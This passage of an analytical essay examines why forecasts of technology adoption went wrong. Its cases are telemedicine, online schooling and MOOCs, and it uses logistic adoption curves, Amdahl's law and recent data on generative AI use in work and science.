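6.57 × 3.61⁵ ≈ 4,030 visits per 1,000 members in 2022,

which is more than all the medical visits of every kind that 1,000 Americans normally make. Growth rates this high usually show only that the starting number was tiny.

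Rural Medicare patients had 42,608 telemedicine visits in 2010 and 257,979 in 2019 (34.8 per 1,000 people), according to *Trends in Outpatient Telemedicine Utilization Among Rural Medicare Beneficiaries, 2010 to 2019* (Barnett, Huskamp and colleagues, 2021). Only 0.9% of these patients had a telemedicine visit in 2019. About three quarters of the visits were for mental health. People with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and similar illnesses were 3% of the rural Medicare population but had 40% of the visits. Across all patients, telemedicine made up around 1% of visits just before the pandemic, according to *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024*.

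Compared with these numbers, Deloitte's forecast for 2014 looks far too high. Deloitte started with 600 million annual visits to general practitioners in the United States and Canada, estimated that e-visits could replace about half of them, and expected up to a quarter of that half to move in 2014. It supported this adoption forecast mostly with the spread of computers, smartphones and broadband, although it admitted that people had been predicting the same thing for 20 years. Its 75 million e-visits would have been about 210 for every 1,000 people, more than thirty times the rate that Barnett and colleagues measured three years later.

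Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. Deloitte's e-visits were mostly online forms that patients filled in for conditions such as sinusitis or acne, and insurers' records may have missed many of these. Deloitte expected only about a tenth of e-visits to be by video, but that would still have been about 21 video visits per 1,000 people, three times the rate for all telehealth in the 2017 claims.

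The Parks forecast is harder to judge because Williams's report of it doesn't name a country. If Parks meant the United States, 130 million consultations would have been about 11% of the 1.2 billion visits Americans make in a year, and a year after the deadline the actual share was still about 1%. If Parks meant the whole world, the forecast was much less extreme.

IHS's forecast for 2020 was more modest. Japsen (2015) reported in *Doctors' Virtual Consults With Patients To Double By 2020* that IHS expected nearly 27 million video consultations in the United States, a little over 2% of all visits, with 5.4 million of them in primary care. At the 2019 pace, the country was heading for about half that total, but the pandemic pushed it far past the forecast. Over 28 million people on Medicare alone used telehealth during the pandemic, according to the American Medical Association, though many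 of them did so by telephone. IHS had expected growth to come from wider insurance coverage, so the fact that the total exceeded its forecast gives little support to its reasoning.

Pai's *Number of medical video consultations, visits to reach 158M annually by 2020* notes that Tractica's forecast of 158.4 million included consultations between doctors. Tractica also expected consultations outside hospitals and clinics to overtake those inside them by 2019. Steady growth from 19.7 million in 2014 to the 2020 figure would have meant about 112 million consultations in 2019. Deloitte later estimated that video made up 1% of doctor visits worldwide that year. At that rate, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have had about 85 million. If that rough estimate is right, Tractica's forecast was about a third too high before the pandemic, a small error for a forecast of eightfold growth.

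### Forecasts made during and after the pandemic

The billion visits Forrester forecast would have been more than 80% of the visits Americans make in a normal year. It attributed 900 million of them to COVID-19, nearly three for every American. *Telehealth Accounted for 8% of Outpatient Visits* (2022), from the American health policy research group KFF, puts telehealth at 13% of outpatient visits in the first six months of the pandemic. A full year at that share would have come to about 156 million visits. Other records show a higher peak, but even the 31.2% that one software vendor recorded in the second quarter would have come to about 375 million visits over a full year. Forrester had evidence against its own forecast, since only 24% of US health care organisations had a virtual care programme in January 2020, and it warned of a shortage of supply.

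McKinsey's $250 billion was an estimate of how much care could become virtual. Its July 2021 follow-up reported that use had "largely stabilized" at 13% to 17% of office and outpatient visits, over two thirds of what McKinsey had thought possible. KFF's figure for March to August 2021 was 8%, and *Temporal Trends* shows a steady 4 to 6% from 2022 onwards. The datasets cover different patients, which may explain part of the difference, but the share kept falling after McKinsey thought it had settled.

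Deloitte did much better in late 2020 than in 2014. It predicted that video would account for 5% of doctor visits worldwide in 2021, up from 1% in 2019. No worldwide count exists to test this, but in the United States, 8% of outpatient visits took place by telehealth in mid-2021. That figure probably includes telephone appointments, so 5% for video alone was about right. Deloitte made this forecast after telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits had passed 40% in a single month, and it still assumed that most patients would go back to the clinic.

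ScienceSoft's forecast was the least excusable, because three years of stable data already contradicted it. In April 2025 the company predicted that around 30% of US medical appointments would be by telemedicine by the end of 2026. *Telehealth May Represent Up to 30% of US Medical Visits by 2026* (Halsey, 2025) gave the range as 25 to 30% and put the current share at 4 to 6%, so use would have had to grow about fivefold in twenty months. ScienceSoft has since rewritten the forecast and now expects one visit in ten by 2030 (*The Future of Telemedicine*). But in January 2026 *Riding the Telemedicine Wave* (Worth, 2026), an interview with two officials of a health information technology society, still gave a figure of up to 30% by the end of the year.

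Before 2020, forecasters mostly expected telemedicine to grow sooner than it did. They underestimated its use only for 2020, and none of their models could have included what happened that year. After 2020, they mistakenly treated emergency levels of use as a minimum from which telemedicine would grow. A sceptic who had watched these forecasts fail for decades could reasonably have predicted in 2019 that telemedicine would stay at about 1% of visits, but the lasting level has turned out to be around five times that.

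### Where telemedicine became routine

The most detailed evidence on telehealth's lasting share of primary care visits comes from the Epic study of 411 million visits, in which two teams worked independently and reached similar conclusions. Bartelt and colleagues found that telehealth's share fell about 30%, from just over 8% in July 2022 to just under 6% in October 2025. Nearly all of the fall came before mid-2023, and the share has since stayed at around 6 to 7%, which they call "a new steady state".

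That is probably a slight underestimate for the country, because Epic's records leave out companies that sell online appointments directly to patients, as eMarketer's *Telehealth use stabilizes, pressuring brands and providers to stand out* notes. eMarketer expects a third of US adults to use telehealth in 2026. Up to 39.3% used it in 2022, according to *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*. So telemedicine has become an ordinary way for a large part of the population to see a doctor, though most of them use it for only a few of their visits.

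In mental health it has become a standard form of care. The American Hospital Association's *5 Key Telehealth Insights* (2026) gives the share of visits by specialty in December 2025:

| Specialty | Share of visits by telehealth |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 28.2% |
| Endocrinology (mainly diabetes and other hormone disorders) | 11.4% |
| Obstetrics | 9.4% |
| Urgent care | 2.3% |

ScienceSoft's forecast of 30% for all of medicine was therefore roughly the share that mental health alone had reached. The mental health share has also been drifting down, from almost a third in Epic Research's *Telehealth Utilization Has Stabilized, Mental Health Departments Continue to See Highest Rates* (2025). A forecaster could have predicted that mental health would lead, since it already dominated telemedicine among rural Medicare patients in 2010 and the Nebraska psychiatrists had started using telemedicine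 in 1959. A forecast based on the specialties that already used telemedicine would probably have been more accurate than one that applied a single growth rate to all of medicine.

The early programmes were a worse guide to who the patients would be. Most aimed to bring doctors to people in remote places, but in the Epic data, patients in metropolitan areas use telehealth at about twice the rate of patients in rural areas and small towns, and the gap persisted throughout the three years. Adults aged 25 to 39 have more than 10% of their primary care visits by telehealth, while the oldest patients, who generally need the most care, use it much less. Patients who prefer to speak Chinese, Portuguese, Russian, Persian or Spanish use it more than English speakers.

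## Adoption curves: how long they take and where they stop

Telemedicine settled at about 28% of mental health visits and about 6% of primary care visits, although psychiatrists and family doctors had much the same video software and went through the same pandemic. American farmers also took up hybrid corn unevenly in the 1930s and 1940s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a growth curve to each state and farming district and described the differences between them with three numbers: when the seed arrived, how fast farmers adopted it, and the final share of land planted with it. Christensen and his co-authors used the same kind of curve to forecast that half of high school courses would be online by 2019. They estimated the speed of adoption from data but assumed that the final share would be 100%.

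### The logistic curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Plotted against time, its share makes an S. The standard equation for the S is the logistic function,

f(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where f is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the starting date. Rearranging it gives

ln(f / (K − f)) = a + bt

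The ratio f / (K − f) compares the share the technology has already taken with the share it can still take. If b is 0.4, the ratio grows by about half every year. The right-hand side is a straight line, so a forecaster who knows K can fit a line to the early years and extend it.

Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, explains how Griliches estimated the start date, speed and ceiling of hybrid corn adoption from the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 132 districts across 31 states. Hybrids reached 10% of the land in parts of Iowa by 1935 but in parts of Alabama only in 1949, largely because breeders had to develop a separate variety for each region and seed companies went to the densest markets first. Hybrids raised yields by about 20%, so farmers gained most where yields were already high. Adoption in those places was fastest and had the highest ceilings. The curves fitted very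 well, but Griliches chose each ceiling by hand, using data up to 1956, when many districts had already levelled off.

Edwin Mansfield, another economist, used the method in 1961 on twelve industrial innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. All twelve eventually reached every large firm, so he could set K at 100% and study only the speed of adoption. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and slower when it cost more to install.

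J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry of General Electric turned the curve into a forecasting tool in 1971 by setting its ceiling at the whole market (K = 1), which leaves only two unknowns. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) states the underlying assumption, that once a new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it will go on to take all of it. Marchetti and colleagues tried the model on about 300 cases of one energy source replacing another. Using only data from 1900 to 1920, they reproduced the world's energy mix fifty years later with an error of about 7%, despite a depression and a world war.

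Their own results also show why the assumption is risky. Each energy source peaked at 60 to 70% of the world market because the next source began to replace it. They also projected, based partly on the plants then planned or under construction, that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000. That was about right, but nuclear's share has since slipped to around 4%, so a forecaster who had extended the curve past 2000 would have been badly wrong.

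### The forecast in *Disrupting Class*

Christensen and Horn explained their method in the 2008 *Education Next* article *How Do We Transform Our Schools?* They divided the new technology's market share by the old one's, plotted the ratio on a logarithmic scale, and looked for a straight line. This is the Fisher–Pry method with the ceiling, K, set at 100%. They wrote that the line "is always straight" when a disruption is under way, and that its slope is usually clear before the new technology reaches 2 to 3% of the market.

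Online enrolments in American schools grew from 45,000 in 2000 to about a million in 2007, when they made up 1% of courses. Christensen and Horn extrapolated this growth and forecast a 50% share in 2019. Christensen allowed for some error in the date, saying "Who knows if it is 2019, 2017, or 2020" (Trotter, 2008, *Online Education Cast as 'Disruptive Innovation'*). He added that the forecast depended on existing projections of teacher supply and of the cost of each kind of teaching. He did not discuss whether online courses might stop short of half.

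Two points are enough to draw the curve for any ceiling K above 1%. The table keeps the 1% share in 2007 and the 22-fold growth since 2000 fixed, and changes only K.

| Assumed ceiling (K) | Slope (b) per year | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 1% | 3.7% | 12.6% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 1% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 1% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 9.6% |

All three curves pass exactly through the 2000 and 2007 figures. They still differ by less than one percentage point three years after the forecast, but by nearly sixty points by 2019.

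The ceiling has so little effect on early data because it acts only through the room that is left. On a logistic curve, the share grows each year at a rate of

b × (1 − f/K)

At a share of 1%, a technology with a ceiling of 100% has lost a hundredth of its initial growth rate, and one with a ceiling of 10% has lost a tenth. In this case, growth would be about 44% a year with the higher ceiling and about 41% with the lower one. Estimates of online enrolment in 2007 were far too rough to show such a small difference. The difference becomes obvious only when the share is near half the ceiling, where absolute growth peaks and begins to slow. By then most of the uncertainty is gone and a forecast is much less useful. More data points between 2000 and 2007 would have helped to estimate the slope but hardly at all to estimate the ceiling.

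*Disrupting Class* forecast a rise from 1% of courses in 2007 to 50% in 2019, which needs a slope of ln(99) / 12, or about 0.38 a year. At that slope, enrolments would have grown about 14-fold between 2000 and 2007. They grew 22-fold, which gives the steeper slope of 0.44 in the table, so the forecast line was probably drawn through all the years' figures, or its slope was rounded down. The forecast was therefore cautious about speed, since a line through only the first and last points would have predicted two thirds of courses by 2019.

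The same method failed less badly for colleges, where better data were available. Farmer (2013), in *MOOCs*, applied it to the share of college students taking an online course, which had risen from 9.6% in 2002 to 31.1% in 2011 in one industry survey. The fitted line had a slope of only about 0.16 a year and crossed 50% in 2015 or 2016. Farmer thought the close fit validated the model. But growth in the number of online students had already fallen from 21.1% in 2009 to 9.3% in 2011, and in federal data the share did not pass 50% until the pandemic. Farmer also recalled that Patrick Suppes, who ran Stanford's first computer-taught course for credit in 1966–67, had predicted that 15% of college students would be taking such courses by 1980. The share reached 15% in 2005.

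### What happened in high schools

Nobody knows exactly what share of American high school courses was online in 2019. Reilly (2017), in *Is K-12 public education being disrupted?*, collected the national estimates that exist. They count school pupils of all ages who took at least one online or blended course, blended meaning a mix of online and classroom teaching:

| School year | Pupils taking an online or blended course |
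|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 1.5% |
| 2007–08 | 2.1% |
| 2009–10 | 3.0% |
| 2011–12 | 5% |

On the Fisher–Pry plot, these figures rise with a slope of about 0.21 a year, a little over half of what the forecast needed. Extending that line gives 50% of pupils in about 2026. The forecast was about the share of courses, which would be lower still. A ceiling below 100% could explain a fall in the slope after the forecast, but so could a general slowdown. The figures also come from different researchers, and the last is a rough estimate from about a dozen sources.

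The estimates stopped after 2012 because schools had begun to mix online material into ordinary classes in so many ways that *Keeping Pace*, the main annual report, could no longer define what to count. The kinds of online schooling it could still count grew slowly or shrank. Between 2011–12 and 2014–15 the number of states that allowed full-time online schools fell from 31 to 25. Some states had capped enrolment in these schools, and many parents could not stay at home to supervise.

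Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) describes online schooling in the year of the deadline. About 310,000 pupils attended full-time online schools open to a whole state or region, and their number was growing by about 6% a year. State-run virtual schools, which mostly provide single courses to pupils in ordinary schools, had almost a million course enrolments. If every full-time pupil took six courses, the two together would come to about 2.8 million enrolments. That is about 3% of the roughly 90 million courses that the 15 million pupils in public high schools take each year, even if every online pupil was in high school. This figure leaves out courses that school districts ran themselves, which seemed to be growing most and had the least data.

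Michigan's data are more useful because the state requires schools to report each virtual course. Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2018-19* (2020) found that about 8% of the state's pupils took a virtual course that year, for a total of almost 640,000 enrolments. Michigan had perhaps 460,000 high school pupils, and a full-time virtual pupil there has about ten enrolments a year. If other high school pupils took as many courses, and four fifths of virtual enrolments came from high schools, as they did the following year, then online courses were roughly 11% of high school courses. That estimate could easily be off by a few points in either direction, but it is far below 50%.

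The share of Michigan pupils taking a virtual course jumped to 29% in the pandemic. By 2024–25 it had fallen back to 11%, or 150,304 pupils, slightly below the year before, according to Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2024-25*. About two thirds of the 984,359 virtual enrolments were in English, maths, science and social studies, which every school teaches. Advanced Placement, the usual example of the courses that disruption theory led people to expect, made up 5,652 enrolments, or 0.6%. Two fifths of enrolments came from alternative schools, which mostly serve pupils who have struggled in ordinary ones.

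### The blended learning defence

Horn answered critics long before the deadline. In Education Next's *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow* (2013), he wrote that the forecast had been for courses delivered online "in some form or fashion", and that the calculations behind it had always pointed to mostly blended courses. In *Avoid The Hype*, a reply in the same magazine to the education historian Larry Cuban, he put the blended share at 90% or more. But another 2013 Education Next article, *While K–12 Schools Resist, Digital Learning Disrupts Higher Education*, called the estimate optimistic from the start and by then out of reach.

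Under this defence, whether the forecast came true depends almost entirely on how much online material a course needs to count as blended. Frost (2011), in *A response to whether online learning is disrupting education*, thought schools would pass 50% well before 2019 on the most inclusive definition. Frost worked for a company that sold online courses, but his prediction looks right. Reilly found that by 2014 most American teaching could already count as blended. If so, the forecast came true five years early, while teachers went on teaching much as before.

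A broader definition would also require a new curve. Christensen and Horn fitted theirs to about a million enrolments in online courses. If any class with some online material counts, the share in 2007 was well above 1%, so a forecast made from their curve can't be scored with the broader definition.

In Michigan, only 5% of virtual enrolments in 2024–25 were in blended courses, which the state defines as those with pupils and teacher in the same building and at least 30% of the content online. Another 87% were in courses in which the teacher was somewhere else or taught at a different time. Schools probably fail to report many ordinary classes that meet the 30% mark, but the records still don't support the prediction that nearly all online courses would be blended.

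In *Post-COVID, cramming edtech in schools goes wild*, Horn (2023) partly revised his position. He still called the forecast "largely right" about the growth of digital learning, citing the same teacher survey as in 2019. But he conceded that he and his co-authors had tied the S-curve to a transformation of schools when the two were unconnected. He thought many of the enrolments behind the curve had probably come from companies building products for traditional schools. This is a more serious error than a wrong date, because the curve described how fast schools were buying products, and Horn and his co-authors had used it to forecast that schools themselves would be transformed.

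### How long adoption takes

A forecast needs a growth rate as well as a ceiling. If the ceiling K is 100%, a technology takes about 4.6/b years to go from 1% to half the market, where b is the slope of the curve. That is 12 years at the slope Christensen and Horn used. For the world's energy sources, the same step takes about 100 years, according to Marchetti and colleagues. The best-known figures for the lag of new technology measure between different start and end points, though people often quote a single "typical" lag.

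| What was measured | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen technologies in 166 countries | Invention | A country begins to use it | 45 years on average |
| Twelve industrial innovations | First use in the industry | Half of large firms use it | 7.8 years on average, from 0.9 to 15 |
| Electricity in US factories | First central power stations | Surge in factory productivity | About 40 years |
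| Medical research | Researchers submit a study | About half of suitable patients benefit | 17 years |

The 45 years come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who in 2010 published estimates covering about two centuries, from steamships to the internet. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve there. Their average includes many poor countries, which raises it, but counts only the years before use begins, which lowers it. They also found that newer technologies had arrived sooner than older ones. The 45-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long a new American technology will take to spread in America. Mansfield's 7.8 years is more relevant, but he looked only at large firms and only at innovations that all of them eventually adopted, so his average excludes failures.

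Adoption can lag because of costs that have little to do with the new technology. Tractors went on sale in 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, but few farmers bought one in those years. Adoption then rose steadily until 1960. Stokey describes work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, who explain the delay by the cost of farming with horses. Horses needed more labour, so tractors became worth buying when farm wages, which had been flat until the mid-1930s, began to climb.

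In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920. Arnett explains in his article on online learning why the gains came slowly. A steam engine in the middle of a factory drove every machine through shafts and belts, and the machines that needed the most power stood closest to it. Managers first replaced only the engine, with one large electric motor, and gained almost nothing. Productivity rose only after they put a small motor in each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. David added that many old factories still worked well enough, so their owners had little reason to rebuild.

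Arnett suggested in 2020 that online learning might need another two decades for the same reason. This may be true, but forecasters could use the same argument to excuse almost any failed forecast. Electric factories had a better layout available, and owners who found it made more money. Nobody has yet shown that a layout that much better exists for schools.

"The Productivity J-Curve" (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a formal model of the delay. A firm that adopts a broad technology such as computing also has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and write new software. National statistics count the hours this takes as a cost but mostly leave out the knowledge and organisation those hours produce, so measured productivity at first understates actual productivity. Later, when the firm benefits from this uncounted investment, measured productivity overstates it. The paper estimates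 the size of the missing investment from stock prices, since investors value firms with a lot of computing at far more than the cost of the equipment. With computer-related investment included, American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. This estimate depends on stock prices being roughly right. The J-curve describes how long benefits take to appear in the statistics, so it doesn't mean that adoption itself has to be slow.

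The 17-year figure for medicine comes from a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. They added up the average delays between a finished study and ordinary care, from publication and indexing to inclusion in reviews and textbooks and then use by doctors. They estimated that only 14% of original research reached ordinary care. They extrapolated the last and longest delay from how quickly use of a few procedures had been rising. When Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed the research on such lags in 2011, they found that studies had used different start and end points, so several estimates near 17 years were not measurements of the same thing. A good part of the delay is also specific to academic publishing and wouldn't apply to a hospital buying a video system.

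### Adoption of AI so far

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Regular surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 45% used generative AI in August 2024 and about 55% in August 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM released its first one, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. Much of the difference is probably due to the cost of starting, since a personal computer was a major purchase in 1984, while ChatGPT was free and ran on machines that people already owned.

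In the same survey, workers spent just under 6% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from about 4% the previous November. As with telemedicine, the share of hours was about a tenth of the share of people using the technology.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. When the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose to roughly one in six. Most American firms are very small, so counting every firm equally gives a lower figure than weighting firms by their number of workers.

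All these numbers are from 2025, and current use is probably well above them because the models have improved a great deal since. More than half of adults had already tried the technology, so a curve fitted to users must level off above half. Jobs and output depend on the share of work instead, and at 6% that was still low enough for ceilings of 20% and 100% to fit equally well. Griliches explained his ceilings by how much farmers in each district stood to gain, rather than by extending early curves, and a forecaster of AI can make the same kind of estimate for each occupation.

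## Bottlenecks: the parts of the work that the technology left undone

In teaching or medicine, the gain from a new technology depends mostly on how much of the work it can take over. A part it can't do becomes a bottleneck when the whole job depends on that part. A student who has watched every lecture still has to do the exercises, and a patient who has described a lump still needs someone to feel it.

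Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. Suppose a share s of the work becomes a times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that took one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/a, so the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

times faster. Take a lecturer who spends 100 hours on a course, 40 of them on lectures and 60 on marking, answering questions and chasing students who fall behind. If recordings cut the 40 hours to 4, then s is 0.4, a is 10 and the course takes 64 hours, which is 1.56 times faster. If recordings cut the 40 hours to nothing, the course still takes 60 hours, which is only 1.67 times faster.

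| Share of the work affected (s) | Twice as fast (a = 2) | Ten times as fast (a = 10) | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

A forecaster can learn about a from an impressive demonstration, but a hardly matters when s is small. Someone who watched a brilliant recorded lecture in 2012 learned almost nothing about how much of a university's work consisted of lectures. Sceptics can also go wrong, because the limit rises very quickly as s approaches 100%, as the last row shows.

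The formula also holds only if somebody still does the remaining work. MOOC providers mostly left it to the student.

### What MOOCs left to the student

A campus course provides explanations, deadlines, marked work, classmates, someone to ask for help, and a grade that counts towards a degree. The MOOC companies reproduced the explanations and automated some of the marking. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers how students used every course that Harvard and MIT had taught on edX up to May 2018. The 261 courses ran 565 times and drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people, who spent about 48 million hours on them, or less than four hours per registration. On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it.

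The share of new learners who signed up for another Harvard or MIT course the following year fell with each intake, from 38% of those who first registered in 2012–13 to 27%, 23%, 12% and finally 7% of those who started in 2016–17. The article's data table gives 10% for that last group. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and then dropped to about half a million a year. Hill (2019), in *MOOCs in Decline*, noted that the companies made up for such losses by signing up more universities. Learners who moved to another university's courses count as lost here, so the figures probably overstate how many people gave up on MOOCs altogether.

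Completion did not improve either. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give the rate for three overlapping groups:

| Year | Everyone who opened the course | Those who said they meant to finish | Those who paid for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

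Many researchers think completion is the wrong measure for MOOCs. Joyner (2022), in *Meet Me in the Middle*, points out that American universities raised their completion rates only as they became more selective, whereas anyone can join a MOOC. Open enrollment also attracts people who are not very committed. One reader who commented on Hill's article had joined courses only to download the texts and recordings for later, so it makes little sense to call that person a dropout.

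This objection invalidates the first column but not the other two. People who only wanted the videos had no reason to say they intended to finish, and about five in six of those who said so did not finish. Even among those who paid, about half did not complete a single course, and an American bachelor's degree takes about forty. Completion is a poor measure of whether MOOCs did people any good, since someone can learn a lot from three lectures. But it matters for the 2012 forecasts that MOOCs would replace colleges, because colleges have to get ordinary students to the end of a long programme.

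In 2017–18, people who had paid made up less than 5% of those who opened a course but 70% of those who completed one. Among everyone else, completion fell from 4.7% in 2013–14 to 1.0%, probably in part because edX stopped issuing free certificates around the start of 2016, which gave non-payers less reason to finish. The gap between payers and non-payers doesn't show how much paying helped, because committed people are also more willing to pay. Joyner found much better retention in Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science, a MOOC-style programme with fees, admission rules and fixed deadlines. In 2021, 68% of everyone who had ever started it had either graduated or was still enrolled.

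If students have to supply the missing parts themselves, those who already have good schooling, free time and a quiet room should do best. In 2017–18 the most developed countries accounted for 56% of enrolments and 69% of certificates, while the least developed accounted for 3.2% and 1.4%. By Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's own figures, the most developed countries supplied 62% of the growth in enrolments up to the peak in 2015–16 and 75% of the growth in certificates, so they overstate the pattern when they say that nearly all of the growth in participation came from rich countries.

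They also explain why the companies could not easily add what was missing. Advisers, tutors and classmates help struggling students most, but this support costs money, and MOOCs save money by leaving it out. They suspect that online teaching that works well for all kinds of students may cost about as much as teaching on campus.

### The San José State trial

In spring 2013 Udacity and San José State University tried adding some of that help. They offered remedial maths, college algebra and elementary statistics for credit at $150 each. The university's lecturers developed the courses with Udacity, which also supplied online mentors to answer questions. The roughly 300 places went to both the university's own students and outsiders, including high school pupils. The pass rate was no higher than 51% in any of the Udacity courses, compared with at least 74% on campus.

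The comparison was unfair to Udacity, because the trial did not assign students at random and some of those in the online courses had already failed remedial maths. In a second run that summer, the pass rate rose to 83% in statistics and about 73% in algebra, but stayed at about 30% in remedial maths. About half of the summer students already had a degree, however, so the two runs mainly show that the courses suited people who already knew how to study. The university did not continue the trial that autumn.

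Thrun told Fast Company, "We have a lousy product", in an interview that *The Year of Un-MOOC-ing* (2013) describes as the tipping point for opinion about MOOCs. He also said that the San José students came from difficult neighbourhoods, often without good access to computers, and that the medium did not suit them. These were much the same people MOOCs were supposed to bring into higher education. *The Year of Un-MOOC-ing* also quotes a New York Times report that San José State was getting good results when lecturers used edX videos alongside classroom sessions. The videos replaced some of the explaining, and the lecturers still did the rest.

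### What video appointments left to the clinic

A video appointment lets a doctor talk to a patient, see how the patient looks and go through readings taken at home. The doctor cannot examine the patient by hand, do most tests, give injections or operate. If these gaps limit telemedicine, its use should be highest in specialties where conversation is a large part of the treatment.

Telehealth use is highest for mental health in every dataset. HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports a study by Terrence Liu and colleagues based on a national survey for 2021 to 2023. Over 45% of visits for mental health conditions took place by telehealth, compared with 3.3% of all other visits. Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast in Medicare claims, with 44% for behavioural health and 9% for primary care.

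Kane's Medicare figures for 2024 allow a more precise test because they cover each specialty separately. Kane's survey of doctors, which covers patients with any kind of insurance, gives a similar ranking.

| Specialty | Spending eligible for telehealth | Eligible spending billed as telehealth | Doctors with over 20% of weekly visits by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 87.3% | 31.2% | 56.9% |
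| Endocrinology | 88.9% | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Neurology | 68.0% | 7.3% | 21.8% |
| Primary care | 88.0% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Cardiology | 43.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Nephrology (kidneys) | 89.8% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 31.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Ophthalmology (eyes) | 41.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The ranking mostly fits. Eye doctors, who need instruments to see into the eye, hardly use video. Neurologists and endocrinologists, who can do much of their follow-up by talking and looking at results, use it more than most. But the eligible share is a poor guide to actual use. For psychiatrists, endocrinologists, kidney specialists and primary care doctors, between 87% and 90% of spending could be billed as telehealth, but the share that was billed that way ranged from 2% to 31%.

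The most likely explanation is that a medical visit is hard to split. Medicare lists the ordinary office visit as a service that doctors can provide by video, and many visits can be done that way. But a patient who also needs a blood test or an examination has to travel anyway, and may as well talk to the doctor at the clinic, even if the hands-on work takes only five minutes of a half-hour appointment. The formula for partial speed-up misses this effect because it treats the parts of the work as separable. Forecasters who add up the tasks a technology can do will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the work will move to it, especially where one person does all the tasks in one sitting.

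The parts of care that telemedicine leaves undone don't explain the whole gap. Psychiatrists rarely need to touch a patient, yet they still billed more than two thirds of their eligible spending as in-person care. Kane also asked doctors whose practices held no video or telephone visits why they held none. Among doctors in practices where remote visits would have been relevant, 60.0% said the practice's doctors preferred to see patients in person, 25.0% cited low payment and 20.5% cited a lack of interest from patients. That preference may come from a real need to examine patients or simply from habit, and the survey can't separate the two.

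A larger share of video visits would not have made doctors much more productive either. Video mostly saves the patient's time and hardly any of the doctor's, so a is close to 1 and the formula gives almost no speed-up, whatever the value of s.

### Scientists with more hypotheses than they can test

AI now speeds up some stages of scientific work much more than others, so science is a good place to look for bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. They reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, and put most of that time back into research. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only scientists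 who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists must be lower. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours means doing the same work about 1.18 times faster.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The formula would lead us to expect this when coming up with ideas becomes much faster but testing them does not.

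AI has also created new work. Of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five, unless the seven hours already exclude checking. The formula omits this extra work because it treats the remaining work as fixed.

The survey's numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and relied on their memories of how their work had changed instead of counting hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth pursuing. If the ideas are weak, a long list of them does not show that discoveries are waiting for laboratory time. About half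 of the respondents also said that AI pushed them towards safer projects.

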